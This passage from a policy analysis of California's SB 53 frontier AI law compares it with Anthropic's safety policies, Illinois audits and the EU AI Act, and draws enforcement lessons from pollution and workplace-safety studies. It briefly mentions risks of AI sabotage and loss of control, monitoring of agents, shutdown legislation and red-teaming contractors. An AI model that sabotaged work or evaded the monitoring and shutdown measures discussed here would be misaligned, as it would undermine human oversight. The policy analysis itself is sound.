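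### Separating the effect of the law from everything else

Other things have also changed since SB 53 took effect. Models have become much better at hacking and at working alone, so developers have more dangerous behaviour to control and more chances to break a promise. Journalists and watchdogs also pay closer attention. If reports of broken promises rise in 2026, the cause could be worse conduct, promises that are harder to keep, or closer scrutiny. The law might have improved conduct even if reports rise.

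Public disputes are also a biased sample. Suppose lawyers at a developer delayed five releases in 2026 because the company had not finished the tests in its framework, but let one doubtful release go ahead. The public would hear about that release but probably not the delays. SB 53 has not prevented every dispute over a framework, but we can't tell from the known cases how many breaches it has prevented.

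## Whether weak laws lower what companies promise and what legislatures do next

SB 53 lets a developer that worries about breaking its safety framework promise less, so compliance could rise while the promises become less useful. A weak law can also lead legislators to pass a stronger one later, or to settle for the weak one. Either effect, on promises or on later legislation, could matter more than anything the law achieves in its first year.

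### Compliance with easy promises

By the 1990s, several scholars of international law had concluded that governments keep most of their treaty commitments without much threat of punishment. They blamed most violations on vague wording, a lack of money or staff, and changing circumstances. They therefore recommended clearer procedures, technical help and more transparency instead of sanctions.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance with treaties was high but disputed the lesson drawn from it. Governments choose which treaties to sign, so a good record may only show that they avoided promising anything difficult. The paper compares treaties to school orchestras. A school board member finds that her district's orchestras make no more mistakes than those in a neighbouring district, although her district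 has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it requires governments to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Their model has two countries that each start with a tariff of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by cheating. The deal therefore holds only if a cheater expects the other country to retaliate for long enough to cancel the gain. As the promised cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In their example, two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

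The historical evidence is mixed. SALT II, an arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, had little enforcement and would have allowed each side's nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. When governments agreed on much freer trade in the 1990s, they also made it easier to retaliate against countries that broke the rules. But the START agreement cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent, even though it had no provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the collapse of Soviet power makes it hard to say how much of that cut the treaty caused.

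Some research suggests that the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals at first required little more than producers were already prepared to do. Governments later replaced its partial cuts with complete bans, so an agreement that begins with easy promises can still become demanding.

### When companies write the standard

SB 53 gives developers the same freedom as the orchestras. Suppose a developer usually spends eight weeks testing a model but thinks it might someday have time for only five. Under a pledge, it might promise eight weeks and apologise if it fell short. Under SB 53, its lawyers may advise it to promise five, or to promise testing "for an appropriate period". The public loses little while the developer keeps testing for eight weeks. But if a rival releases a better model, the developer can cut its testing by three weeks without breaking its promise.

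The argument that weak laws lead companies to promise less is hard to reconcile with the claim that SB 53's penalties are too small to matter. A company that expected no consequences from a breach would have no reason to weaken its framework. Both can be true only if companies fear something besides the fine, such as customers and investors learning that a court ruled against them, or if lawyers recommend cautious wording whatever the penalty.

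Stronger enforcement may not solve the problem either. A government that accepts tougher enforcement in a trade treaty can get larger tariff cuts from its partners, but a developer that writes a more demanding framework gets no such concession from its rivals. If California raised the maximum penalty to $100 million and still let companies choose what their frameworks say, their lawyers would have even more reason to keep the promises vague. A higher penalty is more likely to produce better promises if the law also sets a minimum that every developer has to meet.

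### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic has separated its legal promises from its voluntary ones. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other developer had a safety framework. The policy consisted largely of commitments to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. Shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the company published another document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law.

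Anthropic said that its compliance framework would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what it considered best practice, even where that differed from the law. The policy's third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), adds that the company wants to keep the policy focused on its most important measures instead of expanding it to address every legal obligation.

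| | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary | SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow it |
| Main risks | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control |
| Safeguards | Keeps existing protections against chemical and biological weapons; makes some stronger measures depend on competitors | Sorts models into tiers of risk and explains Anthropic's approach to safeguards |
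| How Anthropic can change it | The board approves the change after consulting an outside trust, and the company publishes the new version by the day it takes effect | The company publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days |

Gallagher, whose Midas Project also criticised OpenAI and Google, argues that the compliance framework is much thinner than the voluntary policy because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. In her view, Anthropic put its detailed commitments in the voluntary policy, which has no legal force, and kept the document that the law covers vague. She says an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed that document, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with.

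Anthropic describes the same framework as an evolution of practices it had followed for years. The framework's list of risks is in some respects broader than that of the voluntary policy, whose version 3.0 has no category for cyberattacks or nuclear weapons. But this doesn't answer Gallagher's objection, because a company can discuss a risk at length without promising to do anything definite about it.

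SB 53's ban on false statements applies wherever a developer makes them, so a promise in a voluntary document is still partly subject to the law. If Anthropic falsely said it had completed a review required by its voluntary policy, California could sue. If the company skipped the review and said so, SB 53 would probably not apply.

OpenAI appears to use one framework for both its voluntary commitments and its legal duties, unlike Anthropic, which has two documents. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI defended its reading of the Preparedness Framework and did not say that a different document governed its legal duties. Two companies can't show what most developers will do, but the dispute gives OpenAI's lawyers a reason to prefer separate documents.

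### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

Anthropic replaced its voluntary policy with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, compares the new policy with the old one. The biggest change was that Anthropic dropped what had amounted to a promise to pause. It had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

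Anthropic also stopped committing to some future safeguards. The old policy promised that, once models could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company would explain how it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 drops that promise. It also makes protecting model weights against theft by hostile governments a recommendation for the whole industry instead of a commitment by Anthropic.

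Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added reporting duties. Every three to six months, it now publishes an assessment of the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. It also publishes a list of safety goals and says whether it has met them, though it does not treat them as firm commitments.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it hasn't yet shown that the risk is contained. The second is when all competitors at that level have strong safety measures and Anthropic's own are worse. It makes no such promise when a careless competitor is close behind, even though it would be most tempted to hurry then.

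Anthropic's old promise was less firm than it looked. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version, in October 2024, widened this exception to cover a competitor that was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily think the company had bound itself more firmly. Williams and Freund explain that under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

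They came to view the change more favorably as they studied it. They thought a promise the company was unlikely to keep was worse than an honest account of what it would do. But they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adopting the new reports.

### Whether the law or competition explains the change

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, models passed most of the quick tests, but longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results and took so long that better models had appeared before they ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the strongest safeguards would be very hard for one company to implement alone.

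The company repeatedly cites competition in its explanation. In its policy, it argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky said the old policy put the company under great pressure to conclude that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, because concluding otherwise could lead to a ruinous delay. He did not think this pressure had led the company to make unreasonable judgements.

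These reasons don't include fear of liability under SB 53, though a company might not admit to that fear. Anthropic dropped the promise less than eight weeks after the law took effect, which looks suspicious on its own. But the law gave the company little reason to weaken its voluntary policy, because Anthropic had already put its legal commitments in another document. It had also started loosening the voluntary policy before SB 53 became law. It widened the exception for competitors in 2024, and in May 2025, four months before Governor Newsom signed the bill, it narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

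The law therefore better explains the separate compliance framework, while competition better explains the loss of the pause commitment. Weak legislation may still have contributed to that loss, because a law that required every leading developer to meet the same standard would have removed much of Anthropic's argument that it couldn't act alone.

Even if Anthropic had kept everything in one document, SB 53 would have let it drop the promise by publishing the change with its reasons, as it did that day. As Anthropic had said, the law stops developers from abandoning commitments "quietly", but it lets them do so openly. The law would have made a difference only if a model had crossed a threshold while the old version was in force and the company had ignored its own rule.

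Companies can strengthen voluntary promises as easily as they can weaken them. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. According to Anthropic (2026), the April versions clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and let the outside trust request independent reviews of the company's risk reports. The clarification adds no obligation, but the power to request reviews gives the trust a check that version 3.0 lacked.

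### The case that weak laws grow stronger

Supporters of a modest first law hope it will make the next one easier to pass. The first law gives officials experience and evidence, settles definitions that later bills can reuse, and gives companies that already comply a reason to want the same rules for their competitors.

The history of audit requirements offers some support. According to CSIS, California legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it before passing the bill. New York legislators cut a similar duty from the first version of the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. Less than a year after Newsom signed SB 53, Illinois required annual audits. National Law Review reports that the Illinois bill had support from both parties and some of the industry. A Michigan bill would also require outside evaluation, but it was far from passing in mid-2026.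 A Massachusetts bill would only require developers to say whether they use outside evaluation.

Anthropic's proposals have become more demanding too. Before California's SB 53 took effect, the company asked Congress for "lightweight" transparency rules. In June 2026 it proposed a law that would require developers to test their models and publish summaries of the results. The law would also let governments block dangerous releases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The proposal (Anthropic, 2026) recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's, so some of the drafting had already been done for that law.

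But the technology changed over the same months. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which had found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS credits this with making even the Trump administration more interested in testing models before release. Illinois and Anthropic might have moved towards stronger rules after Mythos even if California had not passed SB 53.

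California's plans for AI auditing also predate SB 53. Two bills introduced in early 2025, months before Newsom signed it, would have helped create a market for outside checks. The original version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors and rules on their conduct. Neither bill would have required frontier developers to hire an auditor. The bills show that some Californian legislators wanted to build on outside evaluation, but they don't show that SB 53 gave them the idea.

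### The case that weak laws take the place of stronger ones

A modest law can also let legislators claim that they have dealt with a problem and move on. Companies that have adjusted to it may then defend it against anything stricter. SB 53 doesn't fit this account well, because the stronger SB 1047 had already failed and the realistic alternative in 2025 may have been no law.

The greater danger is federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can write a federal law as a floor, which lets states demand more, or as a ceiling, which doesn't. If Congress copied SB 53 as a ceiling, every state would have California's framework duty, but Illinois would lose the audits due to begin in 2028. ARI's complaint that nobody systematically checks compliance would then apply to the whole country.

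The administration has tried to preempt state AI laws since 2025. In its AI Action Plan that July, it recommended limiting AI funding for states with burdensome rules and asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI laws interfered with the commission's work. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state laws it considered cumbersome. Gallagher points out that the recommendations included no federal duty to publish a safety framework, no independent verification and no minimum standards, so states would have lost their rules and received little in return.

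Members of Congress have proposed stronger requirements. In return for a uniform national standard, the first version of the FRONTIER Act would have made frameworks and audits compulsory and required critical incidents to be reported within 24 hours. Trahan's rewrite would allow stricter state laws. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

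As of December 2026, Congress has passed none of these proposals. No federal statute overrides state laws on frontier AI or requires developers to hire an auditor. Any bills the outgoing Congress doesn't pass will lapse in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democratic control of both houses makes a federal law capping requirements at SB 53's level less likely than it was in the summer, but the president could still refuse to sign any bill with audits unless it also preempts state laws.

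### Air pollution and cigarettes

American air pollution law shows how legislatures can build on a weak law. The first federal act, in 1955, mainly paid for research. Acts in 1963 and 1967 gave the federal government limited powers but left most of the work to the states. The 1967 act required states to set air quality standards for regions that federal officials would designate. Three years later, officials had designated only a fraction of the regions they had expected to, and no state had a complete programme.

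In 1970 Congress replaced most of this system. It told the EPA, which President Nixon created that year, to set national air quality standards, and required carmakers to cut some emissions from new cars by 90 percent by 1975. Violators faced fines of up to $25,000 a day, and citizens could sue polluters themselves. The earlier laws had funded research and measurement that the new law could use, and their slow progress gave legislators an argument against leaving the matter to the states. But Congress might have passed a strong law without the earlier ones, because millions of people had joined the first Earth Day that spring and leading politicians were competing to look tough on pollution.

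The federal law on cigarette labels is closer to displacement. In 1964, after the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, the Federal Trade Commission announced a rule that would have required strong warnings on packets and in advertisements. The next year, Congress passed a law that required only a mild caution on packets and barred states from requiring any other health warning on them. Until 1969, the law also barred both the states and the commission from requiring warnings in advertisements. The tobacco industry preferred one mild label to the commission's rule and a variety of state rules.

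Congress strengthened the cigarette warning label in 1970 and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio. But it also barred states from imposing their own health-based rules on cigarette advertising for decades. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that this restriction blocked some lawsuits by smokers who said the companies' advertisements should have carried stronger warnings. A federal AI law with similarly broad wording might block both state requirements like Illinois's audits and claims under general law, such as those in California's suit against OpenAI.

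The 1967 air pollution act also preempted state law. It barred every state except California, which already had emission standards for new cars, from setting its own. California kept that exception in 1970 and continued to set stricter standards than the rest of the country. A weak federal law therefore does less lasting harm if it leaves at least one large state free to go further.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

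Illinois's audit duty is consistent with both the view that weak laws lead to stronger ones and the view that they displace them. Illinois may have learned from California's law, or it may have been able to go further because it had no weak law of its own to make legislators feel that the job was done. Comparing states that already have a modest law with similar states that don't would be a better test. If California and New York add audits or minimum safety standards over the next few years at least as often as other states adopt them, that would support the view that weak laws lead to stronger ones. Displacement would be more plausible if the stronger laws appear only in states that started with no such law.

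The reasons legislators give for later bills would also help show what SB 53 contributed. If a bill responds to a gap revealed by California's yearly summaries of incident reports, which begin in 2027, SB 53 will have contributed something that a pledge could not. Its contribution will be much harder to see if legislators cite only events that became public without the law, such as the Mythos release or the attack on Hugging Face.

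Companies' lobbying may give the earliest sign. OpenAI's request that California add a monitoring duty to SB 53 suggests that the company does not have a settled preference for the current law. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI and other developers supported that duty after legislators had written it into a bill with penalties, or if they asked Congress for a national standard that states could add to.

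## Which enforcement features make the difference

A legislature that wants to strengthen a law like SB 53 could raise the fine, require audits, send inspectors or protect more whistleblowers. Each change addresses a different weakness, and some have almost no effect unless combined with another change. Most of the good evidence comes from pollution control and workplace safety, where researchers can measure the outcome.

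### Powers to demand information

SB 53 has developers write the documents that California receives and gives no agency routine power to request the test results behind them. The attorney general can subpoena a developer, as he did OpenAI, but only as part of an investigation.

The state may not know which companies the act covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies OpenAI as the only large frontier developer publicly known in January 2026. Anthropic had already published a framework to comply with the act, so the true number was probably higher, but companies seldom disclose how much computing power they use. Illinois will require large developers to file a statement of their ownership, locations and contacts, and New York has a similar rule.

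The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission much more power to investigate. The Commission can request the technical documentation that providers must keep, and any further information it needs to judge whether they comply. If this information is insufficient, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code, and can fine providers that give misleading answers.

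If a developer reported that its model had failed a hacking test, California would see only a statement of that result. The European Commission could ask for the full record and, if it showed that the testers had stopped after an hour, run the test again for a day.

These powers can fail if officials don't know what to ask for. A developer can answer a broad question with thousands of pages, or a narrow one so literally that the answer is useless. No study has yet measured what the EU's powers achieve in AI, but an experiment in India shows what can happen when a regulator starts to receive accurate information.

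### Independent audits and the Gujarat experiment

Officials could learn much of what they need to know from audits, without a large public staff, if the auditors are honest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the source of SB 53's "trust but verify" approach, called for outside checks. In a passage that ARI quotes, it calls transparency alone "insufficient" and cites tobacco companies that misled the public despite the available evidence. California legislators still dropped the audits, which would have begun in 2030, according to a California Legislature analysis.

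The best evidence on audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, its most polluting plants have had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution three times a year. Auditors needed a certificate, could lose it for a false report, and could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and could reportedly buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than it usually cost to take the measurements.

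Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and kept 240 of them under the old rules. For the other 233, they made four changes over two years:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 on average.
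- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements, without warning.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit | 83% | 68% |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 6% |
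| Readings actually within the limit, about six months after the last audits | 57% | 60% |
| Average pollution, about six months after the last audits | – | 0.21 standard deviations lower |

Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the auditors' incentives and not from hiring better auditors. The regulator's penalties were the same for both groups of plants, so better information was apparently enough to reduce pollution.

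Honest audits reduced pollution only where a serious penalty was likely. Almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the small rise in the share of readings within the limit could be due to chance. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in more than 70 percent of cases when it found pollution above ten times the limit. It did this in fewer than 10 percent of cases when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit was unlikely to face a serious penalty even if the audit was honest.

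Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. But reports became more accurate when the bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. The experiment also lasted only two years, and with more time auditors might have learned to collude with the people checking them.

Illinois's audits resemble Gujarat's old system in important ways.

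| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Illinois, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The developer, but the fee may not depend on the result |
| Who checks the auditor's work | The regulator, mostly as a formality | Engineers, who repeated 20 percent of measurements | No routine second check |
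| What the auditor examines | Pollution | Pollution | Whether the developer "substantially complied" with the act, and its internal controls |
| Who sees the findings | The regulator | The regulator | The state and the public, with redactions |

The ban on fees that depend on the audit's result removes one temptation to be lenient, and publication lets outsiders look for weak audits. But a developer can still replace a strict auditor the next year, and an auditor with five clients could lose a fifth of its income that way. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors with few competitors have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that American experience suggests this incentive isn't reliable without a regulator.

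Illinois could avoid the problem by choosing the auditor itself and billing the developer. An auditor needs time to learn a developer's systems, so reassigning auditors at random every year would be wasteful. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex industries. There may also be few auditors to choose from. The National Law Review notes that auditors must have demonstrated expertise in frontier model safety.

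The second check is the hardest part of the Gujarat system to copy, because two competent AI evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, while two engineers who sample the same wastewater should get similar numbers. A second auditor could still confirm simpler facts, such as whether and when the developer ran a test and who approved the launch.

### Inspections

Government inspectors don't depend on the company for their income. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, studied randomly assigned inspections by California's workplace safety agency. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 eligible workplaces that weren't inspected, according to HealthDay's *Workplace Inspections Reduce Job Injuries and Related Costs*. The inspected workplaces had 9.4 percent fewer injuries, with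 a plausible range of 2 to 18 percent, and 26 percent lower injury costs. Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or company survival.

In Gujarat, doubling the inspection rate at a random group of plants, from about two visits a year to four, raised compliance only slightly (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). Inspectors had to make the extra visits at random, while the regulator normally concentrated on plants it suspected. The paper estimates that half of all plants received less than one ordinary inspection a year, but the regulator might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Inspections that the regulator chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

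The researchers' earlier report to their funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), offers another explanation. The extra visits led the regulator to cite more plants for violations and threaten more of them with closure. But an actual sanction was still several steps away, so the plants had little reason to act.

The two sets of results are compatible. The California study compared one inspection with none, whereas the Gujarat plants already had about two a year, and a third or fourth may reveal little new. Targeting matters in the United States too. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes a later trial of federal inspections at workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. In a 2023 article on that programme, Johnson, Levine and Toffel found that an inspection reduced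 serious injuries by about 9 percent over five years, and estimated that better targeting could have prevented more than twice as many injuries.

None of the three state AI laws provides for routine inspections. The Commission's power to evaluate models comes closest to this. There are only a handful of developers, so inspectors could visit them all, but they would need to choose what to examine at each one. Suppose a developer makes 300 safety decisions a year, and in one of them managers overrule the safety team to meet a launch date. An inspector who checks ten decisions at random has about a 3 percent chance of picking that one, but would find it by asking for every case in which managers overruled safety staff, provided someone kept a record.

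### Protected whistleblowing

If nobody kept a record, or managers hid it, an employee may be the only source of evidence. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied more than 200 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed about one in six, more than either auditors or the federal securities regulator did. The share was much larger in healthcare, where a whistleblower can often keep part of the money the government recovers. SB 53 offers no reward, so it relies on employees willing to risk their careers without one.

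Whether SB 53 protects an employee depends on what they report and what their job is. California's general whistleblower law already protected employees who reported a breach of any law. SB 53 makes it unlawful for a company to ignore its published framework, so employees who report this are now protected too. SB 53 also protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a serious danger even if no law has been broken. The table follows the Institute for Law & AI's reading.

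| What someone reports | Who has protection |
|---|---|
| A breach of SB 53, such as a false safety statement | Any employee with reasonable cause to believe it |
| A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, without a breach | Only covered employees |
| A danger that might kill 40 people, without a breach | Nobody, because a catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage |
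| Either a breach or a danger, when the person is a contractor or works for an outside evaluator | Nobody, unless a court decides that the person counts as an employee |

Critics object most to the limits in the last three rows. An earlier version of the bill covered contractors as well as employees, according to the California Legislature. The San Francisco Public Press's *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* concluded that late concessions had limited the protection to select safety staff and to cases of serious harm or extreme risk. This is fair to the rule for dangers that break no law, but too harsh on the rule for breaches, which covers every employee.

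Dropping contractors from the act's protection matters because AI companies often hire them for safety work, such as trying to make a model misbehave. A contractor who finds a dangerous ability and reports it to the state could lose the contract and have no claim under the act. Limiting protection to covered employees also creates uncertainty. An information security engineer might qualify, since stolen model weights can cause a critical safety incident, but the engineer can't be sure until a court decides.

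A large developer must also let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. It must give monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to its board. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the law but counts secure internal reporting as a step forward. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a company may still be able to work out who wrote a report, especially if it lets only covered employees use the channel, and that the law doesn't explicitly forbid it to try.

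An employee who suffers retaliation for whistleblowing can sue for damages, a court order and legal fees, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains. If the employee shows that the whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. California's own fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation.

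The newsletter essay *More on SB 53* makes the opposite criticism, arguing that California already had significant protections and that the new ones have "serious side-effects". One possible side effect is that companies will share safety concerns with fewer staff. But the act also gives them a reason to share more, because employees who know the company has reported an incident don't need to report it themselves.

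Illinois protects covered employees in much the same way. The EU's whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors and whistleblowers' relatives who might suffer retaliation. All of these protections are of little use if nobody acts on the report, and California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a covered employee reports a danger that breaks no law.

### Incident reporting

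Duties to report incidents give officials information without anyone having to risk a job. California requires a critical safety incident to be reported within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In Illinois, the standard deadline is 72 hours instead of 15 days, and each report goes to the attorney general as well as the emergency agency, so the attorney general, who can sue, learns of the incident directly.

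Laws on stolen personal data provide some evidence. American states began requiring companies to notify people whose data had leaked in the early 2000s, and adopted these laws at different times. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from such leaks by about 6 percent. This modest effect came from telling the victims, who could then cancel their cards. SB 53's reports are confidential, so they can't help victims or embarrass the company in the same way.

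Reporting duties also miss many warnings. SB 53 defines incidents narrowly, and a developer has no duty to tell the state about a serious danger that hasn't yet caused an incident. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will have to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Even after receiving a report, the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make the developer change anything.

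A reporting duty can also reward companies for not monitoring their agents, because a developer that monitors closely will find more incidents to report than one that hardly monitors at all. A law therefore needs to require monitoring as well as reporting. OpenAI asked California to add a monitoring requirement after the attack on Hugging Face.

### Publicity

Publicising one company's violation can influence many others. In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces with large fines, generally above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000. Workplaces fined just above and just below the cutoff had probably behaved similarly, but only those above it were likely to appear in the news. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this difference in coverage to measure the effect of the publicity.

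After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace's violations, nearby workplaces in the same industry committed far fewer violations and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The evidence suggested that employers mainly worried about how their own workers would react. AI developers may share that worry, since they compete for a small number of researchers who can easily change jobs.

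OSHA's press releases cost little only because the agency had already paid for the inspection and proved the violation. California has little to announce under SB 53. Its yearly summaries of incident reports won't name companies, and the attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. If he published the result of each completed investigation, including those that found no breach, developers would at least learn how the state interprets their frameworks. Illinois will require each developer to publish a redacted audit report, though a developer can redact too much or describe a serious failure in bland language.

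### Penalties scaled to turnover

A fixed maximum penalty matters less to a company as it grows. Under SB 53, a developer with $600 million in annual revenue faces the same maximum as one with $70 billion. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of turnover would be $18 million for the first and $2.1 billion for the second.

A large fine still needs some means of detection. The table multiplies the fine by the chance of punishment.

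| | 1 in 1,000 chance of punishment | 1 in 10 chance of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| $2.1 billion fine | $2.1 million | $210 million |

Only a large fine combined with a reasonable chance of punishment would deter a breach worth $50 million to the company. Raising the fine alone also works less well in practice than in theory. For example, much larger potential fines for American hazardous-waste facilities reduced violations only modestly.

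Regulators may also hesitate to impose fines near the maximum, and a company can appeal for years. If officials would never consider a $2 billion fine for a missing test, developers will expect a much smaller one.

### Orders that change conduct or stop a release

A company can pay a fine and carry on, but an order can require it to run a test it skipped, install monitoring or delay a launch, which may cost far more than the fine. SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for penalties, so California is relying on general law to seek such orders against OpenAI. Stanford Law School notes that the vetoed SB 1047 included deployment bans, mandatory audits and a dedicated regulatory board, none of which SB 53 has. In the EU, the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses.

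In the Gujarat experiment, the plants that cleaned up were the ones that risked closure or the loss of electricity, which is some support for giving regulators such powers. But the experiment did not vary the regulator's powers, so this is weaker evidence than its result on audits.

An order to stop a release also has to come in time. California and Illinois let a developer publish its report on a new model on the day of the launch, so officials may have no warning. If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and no court can recall those copies. A power to stop releases would therefore work better if developers had to notify the regulator some weeks before launch. It would also need clear criteria, since officials could otherwise hold back a model for political reasons.

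### Minimum content for safety frameworks

Every feature so far helps officials enforce what a developer promises in its framework, but the developer can promise very little. SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators, although Brookings describes the frameworks as including independent assessments. A developer could apparently comply by saying that it doesn't use any, and an honest auditor would then have to conclude that it had followed its framework.

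A legislature could require each framework to state, for example, a measurable limit for every dangerous capability it covers, the minimum effort testers must make, and who can approve an exception. Specific promises also make breaches easier to see. Critics could show that xAI had exceeded its own limit on lying because the limit was a number. Compliance with Britain's pay gap rules has been better than with its modern slavery law, which also suggests that specific requirements help, although the two laws differed in other ways.

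A legal minimum for testing can become outdated, or developers may treat it as all they need to do. A law that required a particular hacking test in 2025 might be useless by 2027 if most models can pass or identify the test by then. The legislature could instead let a regulator update the list of required tests, as long as the regulator has staff who understand them.

CSIS sees an emerging consensus on safety frameworks in the laws and bills of California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. If one state wrote a good minimum standard, the others could add it without redesigning their laws.

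### A regulator with technical staff

The 2018 Gujarat study is the best evidence that expertise matters, because inspections were three times as effective when the regulator chose the plants as when they were chosen at random. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. New York City enforced its hiring law without such skill or effort, and the state's auditors found many potential violations that the city had missed.

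The Institute for Law & AI argues that California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general both need specialists who can evaluate incidents and catastrophic risks. New York is creating a dedicated office that developers pay for, and the EU has its AI Office.

Regulators struggle to hire experts because AI companies want the same people and can pay them more. Of the contributors to the Carnegie report on SB 53, one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, one Anthropic and one OpenAI. Officials who hope to work for a developer later may also be reluctant to offend it. Experts without legal powers can only read what companies choose to publish, so a regulator needs both expert staff and the power to demand information.

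### Which features to add first

The table ranks the features by how much each would probably add to a law that only imposes a duty to publish a framework and follow it. The ranking is a judgement based on the evidence in the third column. The last column lists what a legislature would have to assume to rely on that evidence for AI.

| Feature | What it adds to a bare duty | Evidence | Judgement |
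|---|---|---|---|
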